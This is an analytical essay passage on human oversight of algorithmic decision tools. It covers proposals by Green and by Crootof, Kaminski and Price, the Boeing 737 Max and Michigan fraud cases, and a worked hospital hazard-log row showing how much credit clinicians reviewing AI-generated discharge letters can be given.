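Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate before they use it. This would rule out uses that violate basic rights and make it harder to justify algorithms for decisions that need a lot of human discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to test how well they perform with it, ideally on members of the public first and then on the staff who will do the job. It would also have to plan how to monitor them afterwards.

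The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's written justification. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Until an agency proves otherwise, he would assume that human oversight doesn't work. If leaders adopted a flawed tool without such evidence, he would also limit how far they could blame their staff.

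Green's process would take months of experiments and hearings for each tool. The strongest objection is that the delay may leave worse decisions in place. Skitka's students were poor at catching their aid's failures, but they still gave more correct responses overall than students without the aid. Green replies that agencies have other ways to reform, and that his process requires evidence of better decisions. That is fair, but an agency that holds the algorithm to a high standard and never measures its own existing decisions may reject an improvement.

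### Regulating the person and the system together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price want policymakers to decide what role a human should play, and then to regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system instead of just adding a person. An assessor can use the nine roles they identify to reject irrelevant evidence. If a hospital claims that clinicians correct dosing errors, evidence that patients find the clinicians reassuring doesn't support that claim.

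The Boeing 737 Max shows what can go wrong when a person's role is to take over. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing initially blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system called MCAS. Crootof, Kaminski and Price report that the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about MCAS, and that Boeing had considered and rejected a warning light to show that MCAS had failed to activate. A regulator who checked only whether there were pilots on board would have missed these problems.

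This approach requires regulators to learn human factors engineering and write different rules for different fields. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also argues that the law should distinguish between set-ups and assign responsibility according to how effective each one is. The approach's main weakness is that naming a role doesn't show that anyone can perform it. After a class action, Michigan agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination. The role was clear, but 44% of the accusations that humans had reviewed under the old system were wrong. A company might also choose a role that is easy to fill, such as giving reasons for decisions, and avoid any claim that a regulator could test.

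### Giving the human no credit

The most cautious engineering approach is to keep the reviewer but assume they catch nothing, so the design has to make the risk acceptable without them. For systems of interacting AI agents, where real-time oversight may be infeasible, Gaube and colleagues similarly suggest building in guardrails before deployment.

Giving reviewers no credit is a good default, because the safety case then doesn't get weaker when they are tired or busy. But it can be expensive, and automated checks fail too. Some errors are hard to define in advance. Software can compare two doses, but it may not detect that a patient can't open the bottle. If a clinician would notice such problems, giving that clinician no credit could lead a hospital to reject a tool that would be safe enough in practice.

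Even a person who earns no credit can do harm, as the operators did at Three Mile Island, so the analyst still has to count harmful overrides.

### The hazard-log row, rewritten

The invented row for the discharge letters lowered the likelihood of a wrong dose by three grades because "A clinician reviews every output". If each grade represents a factor of ten, that reduction assumes clinicians miss no more than one error in 1,000. A miss rate of 10% would justify lowering the likelihood by only one grade. Showing that clinicians meet the stricter rate would take about 3,000 planted errors without a single miss.

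The rewritten row adds an automatic check and makes a smaller claim for the clinician.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Discharge letter gives ten times the prescribed dose |
| Cause | AI tool misreads the prescription record |
| Risk before | 4 of 5 (likelihood high, harm major), with nobody checking |
| Automatic measure | Software compares each dose with the prescription record and blocks any letter that differs. Claim: misses at most 1% of wrong doses |
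| Human measure | Before signing, a clinician compares each dose with the original prescription, shown beside the letter. Claim: misses at most 10% of the wrong doses that pass the software |
| Working conditions | At most 12 letters an hour; clinicians can correct a dose without anyone's approval |
| Test of the software | 299 wrong doses, none missed |
| Test of the clinicians | 61 wrong doses inserted after the software check, across all clinicians and shifts; at most two missed |
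| Harmful overrides | A pharmacist checks every dose a clinician changes, before the letter goes out |
| Next test | After each update to the tool, or if the workload exceeds the limit |
| Risk after | 2 of 5 (likelihood very low, harm major) if both pass; 3 of 5 if only one passes; 4 of 5 if neither does |

To test the clinicians, the hospital inserts errors after the software check, because clinicians may look less carefully when they know that software has already compared the doses. Testing them without the software could therefore make the two checks together look safer than they are.

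If clinicians miss three of the 61 errors, they lose their credit and the rating rises to 3. The hospital can then give them more time, improve the screen or strengthen the software, and test again. It can also decide that a rating of 3 is acceptable and keep the clinicians for other reasons.
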